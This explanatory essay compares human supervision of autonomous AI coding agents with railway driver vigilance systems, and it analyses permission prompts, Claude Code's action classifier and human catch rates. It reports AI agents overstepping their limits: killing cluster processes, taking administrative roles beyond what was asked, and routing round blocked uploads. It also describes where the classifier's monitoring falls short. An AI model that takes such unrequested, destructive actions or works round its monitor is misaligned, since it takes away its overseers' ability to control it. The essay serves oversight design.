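# Keeping human monitors of autonomous AI agents engaged: lessons from the railways

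## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person watches, ready to step in if something goes wrong. Railways have worked this way for decades. Equipment in the cab holds the train's speed or stops it at signals, and the driver (locomotive engineer in American usage) has less and less to do. Software work has lately moved in the same direction. An AI agent, a system that takes many actions in sequence towards a goal, can run commands and edit files for hours while one person is responsible for the result. Faults are rare in both jobs, and after a while people tend to stop looking for them.

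The person in either job is a human monitor. To do the job, they need to be engaged, which means being able and ready to notice a fault, understand it and act in time. A monitor can be at their post, awake and pressing the right buttons, without being engaged.

### The two jobs

How much a driver still does depends on the equipment. Cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen, while the driver still reads the signals, brakes for them, sounds the horn and watches the track. Positive train control (PTC), a US system, stops a train automatically before it passes a stop signal or exceeds a speed limit. The driver does the rest of the driving, and PTC does not detect a truck stuck on a crossing. Automatic train operation goes further. *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) sets out its grades. In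 grade 1, a person drives without automation. In grade 2, the system drives while the driver stays in the cab, supervises and remains responsible for safety. Grades 3 and 4 have no driver aboard. Grade 2 is therefore the closest railway equivalent to supervising an AI agent.

An agent's supervisor in 2026 often watches even less than that driver does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to rely on permission prompts, which ask a person to approve one action at a time. On individual and team subscriptions, the default is now an automatic classifier that allows or blocks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blocked agent usually finds another route or asks the person, and the prompts come back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's manual page *Agent view* describes a screen that lists all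 the running sessions under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", each with a one-line summary written by a small language model. The supervisor answers questions and reviews finished work, but otherwise has little reason to open the full transcript.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who opens three or four such sessions at once and checks in when needed. One agent that he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (proposed code changes) for review. OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to its agent Codex, similarly tells users to treat such a run as a background task "you don't need to monitor". Both sources are vendors' accounts of their own products, and the customers in them are satisfied ones, so they are good evidence of how the makers expect people to work, but not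 of how often a long run goes wrong.

### Why attention lapses

The oldest experimental evidence dates from the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips on their screens as a patrol wore on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the scientist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. According to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement, and they have reproduced it many times since. Mackworth found that urging people to pay special attention had no effect, but that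 a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. They usually study the question with signal detection theory, which assumes that the observer has noisy evidence and reports a signal when the evidence is strong enough. The strength required is called the criterion. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve when there is no signal and another when there is. The distance between the curves' centres, divided by their standard deviation, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′. If d′ is 2 and the criterion is one standard deviation above the no-signal centre, the observer catches 84 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of non-signals. Raising the criterion by one more standard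 deviation reduces false alarms to about 2 per cent and detections to 50 per cent, even though sensitivity has not changed.

Two experiments published in 1963 disagreed, one finding a stricter criterion and the other a loss of sensitivity. Observers may also look away for stretches at a time, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two effects. The difference matters to designers because a clearer display may help someone whose sensitivity has dropped, but it won't help someone who isn't looking at it. A stricter criterion may even be reasonable, since a person who has learned that faults are rare ought to want more evidence before raising an alarm, and more still as the automation becomes more reliable.

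We can't assume that Mackworth's curve holds in a train cab or an office. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic laboratory task and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on car drivers. The tasks that were part of ordinary driving had, on average, 36 per cent of the features, and the publications gave too little detail to judge another 46 per cent. Results also conflict for more complex displays, and an agent's transcript is much more complex than a clock face. In one experiment with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. In others, with between 6 and 36 sources to watch, it hardly appeared over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. The laboratory work supports the view that willing, trained people miss rare events, but it does not show when an agent's supervisor stops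 being useful.

Busy people miss faults too, not only bored ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on two related effects. Complacency is checking an automated task too little, and it appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the monitor's attention. Automation bias is relying too heavily on an imperfect decision aid, either by missing what the aid fails to flag or by following it when it is wrong. Both effects occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A memo asking supervisors to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much, just as Mackworth's urging had little effect. An engineer with four agent sessions open and other work in the next window is working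 under the conditions that produce complacency.

Some of that reduced checking is sensible, because reading everything an agent does wastes time if the agent really is doing a good job. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking more when the stakes were high and less when time was short or the system had done well so far. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. But the same habit carries over to times when the system is doing a bad job, and several of the interviewees noticed their lapse only after something had visibly gone wrong.

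*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that even a monitor who notices a fault may no longer be able to deal with it. The paper is about chemical and power plants, and people who study automation still start from it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automatic control fails. But operators gain and keep the ability to take over by running the plant. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target, as a beginner would. Knowledge fades too, and people who have only ever watched never acquire it. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of the time were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes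 before their shift to build up that picture, but a monitor called by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge argued that a person cannot confirm in real time that a computer has decided correctly. A company installs the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, so the person asked to check it can only judge from outside whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge based this argument on scattered studies and long acquaintance with process control rather than an experiment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend it to AI agents and make the stronger claim that oversight degrades the overseer's abilities. That is plausible, and one of the Singapore interviewees did speak of coding skills "getting rusty", but there is still little direct evidence that months of supervising agents make a person worse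 at supervising them.

### Three ways a monitor fails

For design purposes, these are three different failures, because a measure that works against one can be useless against the others. They look alike from the outside because in each case something went wrong and the person did not stop it.

In the simplest case, the monitor is absent or asleep. Railways built their oldest defences against this. A deadman control is a pedal or handle that stops the train when the driver releases it. An alerter sounds an alarm when the driver has done nothing for a set time, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops the train automatically with a "penalty brake". Absence is harder to define with AI agents, because their makers now market it as a benefit. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Whether that is a failure depends on whether anyone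 was relying on a person to be watching at that moment. If the plan relies on a supervisor to stop a bad deletion at 3 a.m. and the supervisor is asleep, the failure is more accurately the plan's than the supervisor's.

A monitor can also respond on time but out of habit, regardless of what is on the screen. Plant managers used to make operators keep a written log so that they would have to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". Anthropic says that approving an agent's permission prompts can also become habitual, and one interviewee who supervises agents described long exchanges made up of little more than "yes", "no" and a request to fix whatever had not worked. A record of such a session would show the person taking part throughout, even if they were responding out of habit.

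In the remaining kind of failure, the monitor pays attention but cannot tell that the work is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent delivered correct code, code that visibly failed a set of hidden checks, or code with a silent defect, an error that those checks did not catch. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, heart signals and every interaction with the interface. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks. Others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the error, or misread it when they had it.

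The experimenters planted those defects, so the study doesn't measure how common silent defects are in ordinary work. It does show that people can feel watchful without being effective, and that an alarm for inattention would have missed part of the problem. The participant who misread the evidence was already looking at it, and needed better evidence, more knowledge of the code, or a colleague's help.

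### Where the comparison breaks

A train moves along one track. It can go too fast, go where it should not, or hit something, and engineers have had well over a century to list the ways these things happen. To measure how quickly 43 professional drivers noticed an obstacle, Cogan and colleagues could reduce the hazard to an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres on a side, that appeared 800 metres ahead in a simulator. Drivers only had to sound the horn when they saw one. At 160 kilometres an hour, the train covers that distance in 18 seconds, so the time available is also known.

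A person supervising an AI agent has no single kind of failure to watch for. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, send sensitive information elsewhere, exploit software vulnerabilities, make unauthorised payments or make private data public. The classifier at Anthropic stopped three actions inside the company that have almost nothing in common. In the first, an upload to an internal drive had failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, an agent began killing processes across some two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. In the third, somebody had asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A supervisor who is excellent at spotting one of these could still miss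 the others.

The railway's great advantage is that, with few exceptions such as a fire in a tunnel, a stopped train is safer than a moving one. This is why a device can be allowed to brake without assessing the situation. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but noted that a process like an aircraft in flight needs stabilising instead. Both cases occur with AI agents. Halting an agent that is reading documentation loses a few minutes, but halting one halfway through moving a company's customer records between databases may leave both copies unusable, in which case the person who pressed stop has caused the harm.

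Trains also tend to fail more visibly than AI agents. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent's work can be fluent and complete but wrong, and the supervisor may be reading an account of it that a language model also wrote. Railway experience is therefore most useful for problems of absence and habit, where human weaknesses are much the same in both jobs, and least useful for errors in work that looks right.

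An agent's supervisor often has more time than a train driver does. A train keeps moving toward a hazard while the driver decides what to do, but an agent can often wait before a risky step until someone has reviewed it. Much of what an agent does can also be undone if someone kept a copy of the original.

### The overnight run

An invented example helps put numbers on these decisions. In an overnight run, one supervisor is responsible for one agent, which works for 8 hours and takes 2,400 actions. Of these, 24 are irreversible, such as emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a file. The run is about as long as the one at Nuro. The other figures don't come from a real system, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

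The agent acts 300 times an hour, or once every 12 seconds. Events came faster than that in vigilance experiments, but each was only a flash or the step of a pointer, whereas one of the agent's actions may be a page of code. Spending 30 seconds on each action would take the supervisor 20 hours, and the run lasts 8. One action in a hundred is irreversible, which means one every 20 minutes if they are spread evenly. In the first half hour, when Mackworth's observers were at their best, the agent takes 150 actions, of which one or two are irreversible. The other 22 or 23 irreversible actions come later in the night, and on the supervisor's screen they look like any other action unless someone has identified them beforehand.

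## Choosing which agent actions a person must decide

Designing a supervisor's job starts with deciding which hazards an automatic check will handle and which a person will. If that division leaves the supervisor with more decisions than anyone could make carefully, no alarm or display added later will help.

### What positive train control leaves to the driver

American railways use both alerters and PTC to guard against inattentive drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, considers PTC the better way to prevent collisions. The NTSB's *Collision of BNSF Coal Train* (2012) describes alerters as a last resort. It reports on an accident at Red Oak, Iowa, in which the driver had kept silencing the alerter without braking. Congress required PTC after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008. PTC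 is a much bigger undertaking than alerters, and the railways took more than a decade and roughly $15 billion to design and complete it, according to AP News (2024).

Even so, the NTSB concluded that PTC as then designed would probably not have prevented the accident at Red Oak. Signals divide a railway line into blocks and normally keep two trains out of the same block. To keep traffic moving, railways sometimes let a second train into an occupied block at "restricted speed". That train must stay below a fixed limit, 20 miles an hour on this railway, and go slowly enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see. PTC could enforce the fixed limit to within 3 miles an hour, but it did not track the rear of the train ahead or measure how far the driver could see. The next place it would have stopped the coal train was a red signal beyond the standing train.

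In federal accident records from 2001 to April 2011, the NTSB found 58 rear-end collisions in which a crew had broken the restricted-speed rule, and it concluded that PTC was unlikely to prevent similar ones. Such collisions still happen under PTC. At Easton, Pennsylvania, in March 2024, a freight train under PTC ran into a standing train at 13 miles an hour, well below the limit. The driver knew there was a train in the block but assumed it was still moving, and first saw it on a curve, about eight car lengths away. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025) notes that safety at restricted speed depends on the crew's vigilance and judgement, "which can be unreliable". The agency recommends better training for now, but since 2012 it has also asked for PTC that detects the rear of a train.

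PTC enforces the part of the rule that a computer can measure and leaves the part that takes judgement to the driver. An automatic check on an AI agent is likely to have a similar gap, so a designer should find out what the check can't measure before deciding what to ask of a person. Train drivers pass a signal at the start of the stretch where they must rely on their own judgement, but an agent's supervisor usually gets no such notice.

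### How Claude Code's classifier works

The action classifier in Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic has described it in detail. Claude Code uses the classifier in auto mode, which is the default mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software sorts an agent's actions.

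Tools that only read or search run without a check. So do commands that the user has allowed by a rule, unless the rule is broad enough to let any code run. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review and undo the changes. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

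The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through the same material and clears most of the false alarms. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that a persuasive excuse or a malicious web page could not influence the decision. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, or sending data to a service the user never mentioned.

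In a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The classifier missed about nine (17 per cent) of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because file edits bypass the classifier.

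In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. This is the gap in the automatic check, as sighting distance is the gap in PTC. A person who knows what they meant by a request has information the classifier lacks.

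### The experiment with 1,053 testers

People may not use that information when a prompt appears. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with a coding agent in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The classifier judged the same commands.

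The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate (the share of faults a monitor finds and stops) of 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0 per cent. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands the person had approved, and that the person refused only 6 the classifier had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

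| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either one is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943, so adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The gain is small partly because people did especially badly on the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands that were hard for the classifier were hard for people too.

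Unlike a real supervisor, the testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. Someone looking after a company's customer database has more reason to read a prompt. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the dangerous command was obvious, whereas a real agent's overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is what one would expect if approving had become a habit. But unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, the testers who saw it late may have been people who clicked through prompts faster from the start.

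Some of Anthropic's 52 real cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own systems do stop some of the things an agent should not do. The general result, that people who click through many prompts catch little, is safer to rely on than the exact figure of 13.6 per cent.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database or worse, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

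Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real stakes, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones a company's customers depend on), and Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches to it for that work. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm because people choose manual approval for more dangerous jobs. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

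People who saw fewer prompts would be fresher, but even the testers' early rate was only about 17 per cent. They might even do worse, since people tend to miss faults more often when faults are rare. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports more encouraging results from a simulated day in which an agent handled email, travel and purchases. None of the 113 participants worked in software. Those who had to approve all 18 of the agent's actions stopped 59.6 per cent of the ones that went beyond the task.

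Several things besides the number of prompts could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants had frequent reason to refuse. Another group in the experiment set rules in advance and so saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average. They approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every action. Their own rules determined which prompts they saw, so this isn't a clean test of prompt numbers, but it doesn't support the idea that cutting prompts is enough to make people careful.

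### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. For 5 per cent the rule allowed any command, and for another 43 per cent it allowed a programming language such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as permissive. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

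People also rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic report, new users fully automate approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be a better use of their attention, but it works only if they keep watching.

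Developers who are careful in other parts of their work are not necessarily careful when an agent asks for approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43 per cent), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in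 the survey. These results are self-reported, but few people would exaggerate how often they approve actions without looking closely.

However, these numbers understate how selective people are. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third said they skim permission requests and a fifth said they approve them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People already give more attention to actions that could do more damage, and designers can help by removing the low-risk requests that use up that attention.

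### Why a plan is easier to judge than a command

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of the difference may arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, and because users often reject a plan just to ask for changes. The figures show that people who rarely refuse a command will readily object to a plan, but not that reviewing plans prevents dangerous actions.

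To judge a command, a person has to know what it will do, and the approval prompt may not show that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a Python file called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid the prompts.

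A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, which the user knows better than anyone. It also arrives before the work begins, when the user is thinking about the task and can easily change direction. And it can reveal the problems that developers most often step in to correct. Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, 54 per cent because its approach is wrong or too complicated, and 51 per cent because it has changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

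Approving a plan can't replace checking the actions, because even a reasonable plan to remove old customer records may be carried out with a command that deletes the wrong table. The agent should also stop and ask when it has to depart from the approved plan. A prompt for a single action can have some of a plan's advantages if it describes the effect instead of the command, for example "permanently delete 4,000 customer records; no backup exists". Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without scrutiny. They may simply be more careful, but a diff gives a reviewer something definite to check.

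### Comparing the options

A designer can divide the decisions in six main ways, and most real systems combine several of them.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Each command before it runs | Short sessions on sensitive systems | Approval becomes a habit, or people turn the prompts off |
| Rules by reversibility and stakes | Only the kinds of action on a list | Work with familiar kinds of action | A command's real effect may not match its category |
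| Classifier with escalation | Whatever the classifier refers | Long runs with varied actions | The person never sees what the classifier wrongly allows |
| Forbidden actions | Nothing during the run | Damage that no task requires | The list is never complete |
| Plan approval | The approach, before work starts | Tasks that an agent could misunderstand | Actions can depart from the plan |
| Review of finished work | Whether to accept the result | Work that people can undo | It comes too late for anything irreversible |

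Rules usually take the form described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), in which software checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. Where an action belongs depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Editing a draft is reversible and could do little damage, so it needs no human approval. Changing a live website's settings could do serious damage even if someone can restore the old ones, because customers may suffer in the meantime. Deleting a scratch file is irreversible but does little harm. A person is most needed for actions that are irreversible and could do serious damage, such as paying a supplier or emailing every customer.

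*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose intermediate setting lets an agent read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's working folders without approval. Writing anywhere else always requires approval, because a change to the agent's own settings could widen its permissions. Submitting a job also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The companies in Vorwerck's article set similar limits. Engineers at Nuro forbid commands that delete whole folder trees, and an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

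Designers can also make some irreversible actions reversible, so that the supervisor can review them later. For example, the agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and leave emails in an outbox instead of sending them. This doesn't work for every action. If an agent sends a password to an outside server, restoring a backup won't make the password secret again.

Whoever runs the system should probably write the rules, because supervisors who write their own tend to put the decisions off. Yan asked one group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Part of the difficulty was that a category could include both wanted and unwanted actions. Spending money covered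 an airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had asked for, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for the whole category.

Software could instead learn the rules from a person's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues predicted people's choices about sharing personal data, with 85 per cent accuracy. But if a person had approved requests out of habit, the software would learn to approve them too, and Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

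Escalating actions to a person can make a good classifier less effective. In auto mode a block normally stands, but in other designs the classifier refers a suspicious action to a person, who makes the final decision. Yan tested this arrangement with 44 people. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, along with three legitimate ones, but people approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, which reduced the catch rate from 100 to 54 per cent. Much of this overreach was mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have welcomed it. Wherever a person can overrule the classifier, the final catch rate is the share of faults that the classifier refers multiplied by the share of those that the person refuses.

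For the worst actions, then, it is better to have a block that nobody can click away. Auto mode blocks sending a company's code or passwords to an outsider in this way, and a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In a response to Anthropic's study, Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, agreed that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the commands through. Willison favoured going further and running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For example, an agent without the password to the production database can't delete the database, whatever the classifier or the supervisor decides.

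Reviewing finished work lets a person see the whole result at a time they choose. It suits changes to code, which stay separate from the main version until someone accepts them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin stops for a decision on its plan and again for a decision on the finished change. But an agent can read a secret or delete a file elsewhere without leaving any trace in the code it hands over. Only 20 per cent of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions, so most reviewers would have no record of such actions.

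### How much to leave with people

The best argument for keeping people in the decision is that authorisation comes from them. The classifier's typical mistake was to find permission where there was none, and the user can often say immediately whether they gave it. Another argument is that, as the engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck, "you're still responsible for what happens", and it is hard to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no chance to make. A third is that every user of a classifier shares its blind spots, so an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them, though the maker can also fix it for all of them. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic's changes reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 per cent.

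The case for removing routine prompts is that they provide little protection and drive people to choose setups that provide even less. A quarter of sessions start with no checks, and Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto toward the same choice. Prompts also leave a record of the user approving whatever went wrong, even if there were 300 in a row and no one could have read them all carefully.

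The arguments for keeping people apply to a few consequential decisions, while the arguments against prompts apply to hundreds of routine ones, so a designer can accept both by letting an automatic check handle the routine actions and giving people a short list of the rest. The evidence is good for the automatic check but thinner for the short list. Yan's 59.6 per cent is the most promising figure for human approval, but at that rate people still let through about two in every five overreaching actions. A short list gives supervisors time to decide well, but they also need the means to judge the actions on it.

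### Sorting the overnight run

If the supervisor of the overnight run approves each of the 2,400 actions and takes 20 seconds each time, the reviews take 13 hours and 20 minutes. The agent has to wait during each review, so its 8 hours of work would take 21 hours and 20 minutes. Anthropic's testers were catching about 5 per cent of dangerous commands by the fiftieth prompt, which the supervisor would reach within the first half hour. If the classifier is also running, the study suggests that the reviews would raise the catch rate by little more than half a percentage point.

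If the supervisor reviews only the 24 irreversible actions, they can spend 5 minutes on each and finish in 2 hours. Each decision gets 15 times as long, and the total review time falls to less than a sixth of what it was. The supervisor then has time to look up which customers an email will reach, or to check that a backup exists before the agent deletes the original.

These figures assume that the software sorts the actions perfectly. Yan also tested a language model that sorted tools by their descriptions. It failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have let through. The test included many deliberately difficult tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary night. At those rates, about 3 of the 24 irreversible actions would run without a person's approval, and about 95 of the other 2,376 would go to the supervisor needlessly,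 taking almost 8 hours to review at 5 minutes each. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, like the one Anthropic measured for its classifier, the supervisor would have about ten needless reviews, taking less than an hour. Because nearly all the actions are harmless, a small change in the false alarm rate greatly changes the supervisor's workload.

The 24 decisions are also spread through the night. If the supervisor is asleep, an agent using ordinary permission prompts might wait from the first decision until morning. Auto mode, if it runs without a screen on which to ask a person, ends the run at the point where it would otherwise bring the prompts back. It would be better for the agent to prepare the irreversible actions overnight, carry on with whatever doesn't depend on them, and present them together in the morning, when the supervisor is awake to spend the 2 hours on them. Where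 later work does depend on an irreversible step, the designer has to choose between a slower run and a supervisor on night duty.

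## Setting a presence check and an automatic stop

A night supervisor can stop an agent's bad action only if they are present and awake, and the agent will carry on in the same way if they are not. A designer who relies on one has to decide how often to check on them, how long to wait for an answer, and what the system should do if none comes. Railways have been making these decisions for about a century.

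### From the deadman control to the alerter

The deadman control, which stops the train when the driver lets go, is the simplest check. It works well if the driver falls off the seat or walks away. But a slumped body or a heavy object can hold a pedal down. In January 2003, a driver at Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack and lost consciousness. The deadman control failed to stop the train, which left the track on a curve at high speed, killing the driver and six other people.

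The German equivalent, Sifa (from the German for "safety driving circuit"), requires a change of pressure instead. In the common version, the driver holds down a pedal or button for up to 30 seconds and then briefly lets go, which restarts the timer. If the driver doesn't let go, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5 and the train brakes automatically at 35. A weight left on the pedal will therefore stop the train. At 160 kilometres an hour, the train travels nearly 1.6 kilometres in the 35 seconds before it starts to brake. Another version uses distance as well as time.

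Sifa still makes the driver do something unrelated to driving every half minute. An alerter treats driving as a sign that someone is there. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines it as a device that monitors some of the controls the driver uses. Once the alarm's lights and sounds begin, the driver can prevent the penalty brake by moving a control or pressing a reset button. The alarm will sound often on a long, quiet stretch but may never sound while the driver is busy braking and using the horn.

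### How American railways set the timer

Since January 2017, any locomotive leading a freight train at more than 25 miles an hour has needed a working alerter. The legal website FindLaw reproduces the rule as it stood in January 2025. Six actions restart the alerter's timer: moving the throttle, either of two brake handles or the horn handle, switching the bell, and pressing down the handle of the locomotive's own brake. At least three of these, plus a manual reset, must work at any time. On locomotives that first entered service on or after 10 June 2013, a visual warning must appear at least five seconds before the alarm sounds. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US railway safety, explains in *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) that several resets should make the driver less likely to repeat one by reflex.

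The timer's setting in seconds is 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds. The interval shortens as speed rises so that the train travels roughly the same distance between checks. The formula gives 120 seconds at 20 miles an hour and 40 seconds at 60. In both cases the train travels 3,520 feet, or two thirds of a mile. The distance can vary because of the 10-second tolerance. At 60 miles an hour, an alerter set anywhere from 30 to 50 seconds complies, so the train may travel between 2,640 and 4,400 feet between checks.

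More frequent alarms are also harder to sleep through. At about 4:15 one morning in July 2005, two freight trains collided head-on at Anding, Mississippi, killing all four crew members. One train had passed a stop signal, and its leading locomotive had no alerter. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the NTSB worked out that an alerter would have activated four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the previous signal. The investigators thought it unlikely that the driver could have reset it that many times by reflex without becoming more aware.

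Below 20 miles an hour, the formula would allow very long gaps, such as four minutes at 10 miles an hour. The railways' trade association asked for a maximum of about 120 seconds, and in December 2012 the Federal Railroad Administration agreed, setting the interval at 110 to 130 seconds for all speeds below 20. The agency cited the collision at Red Oak as an example of how a few seconds can matter even at low speed, although neither version of the rule would have saved the two people who died there. The train was travelling at about 23 miles an hour, and its alerter was about seven seconds from activating again.

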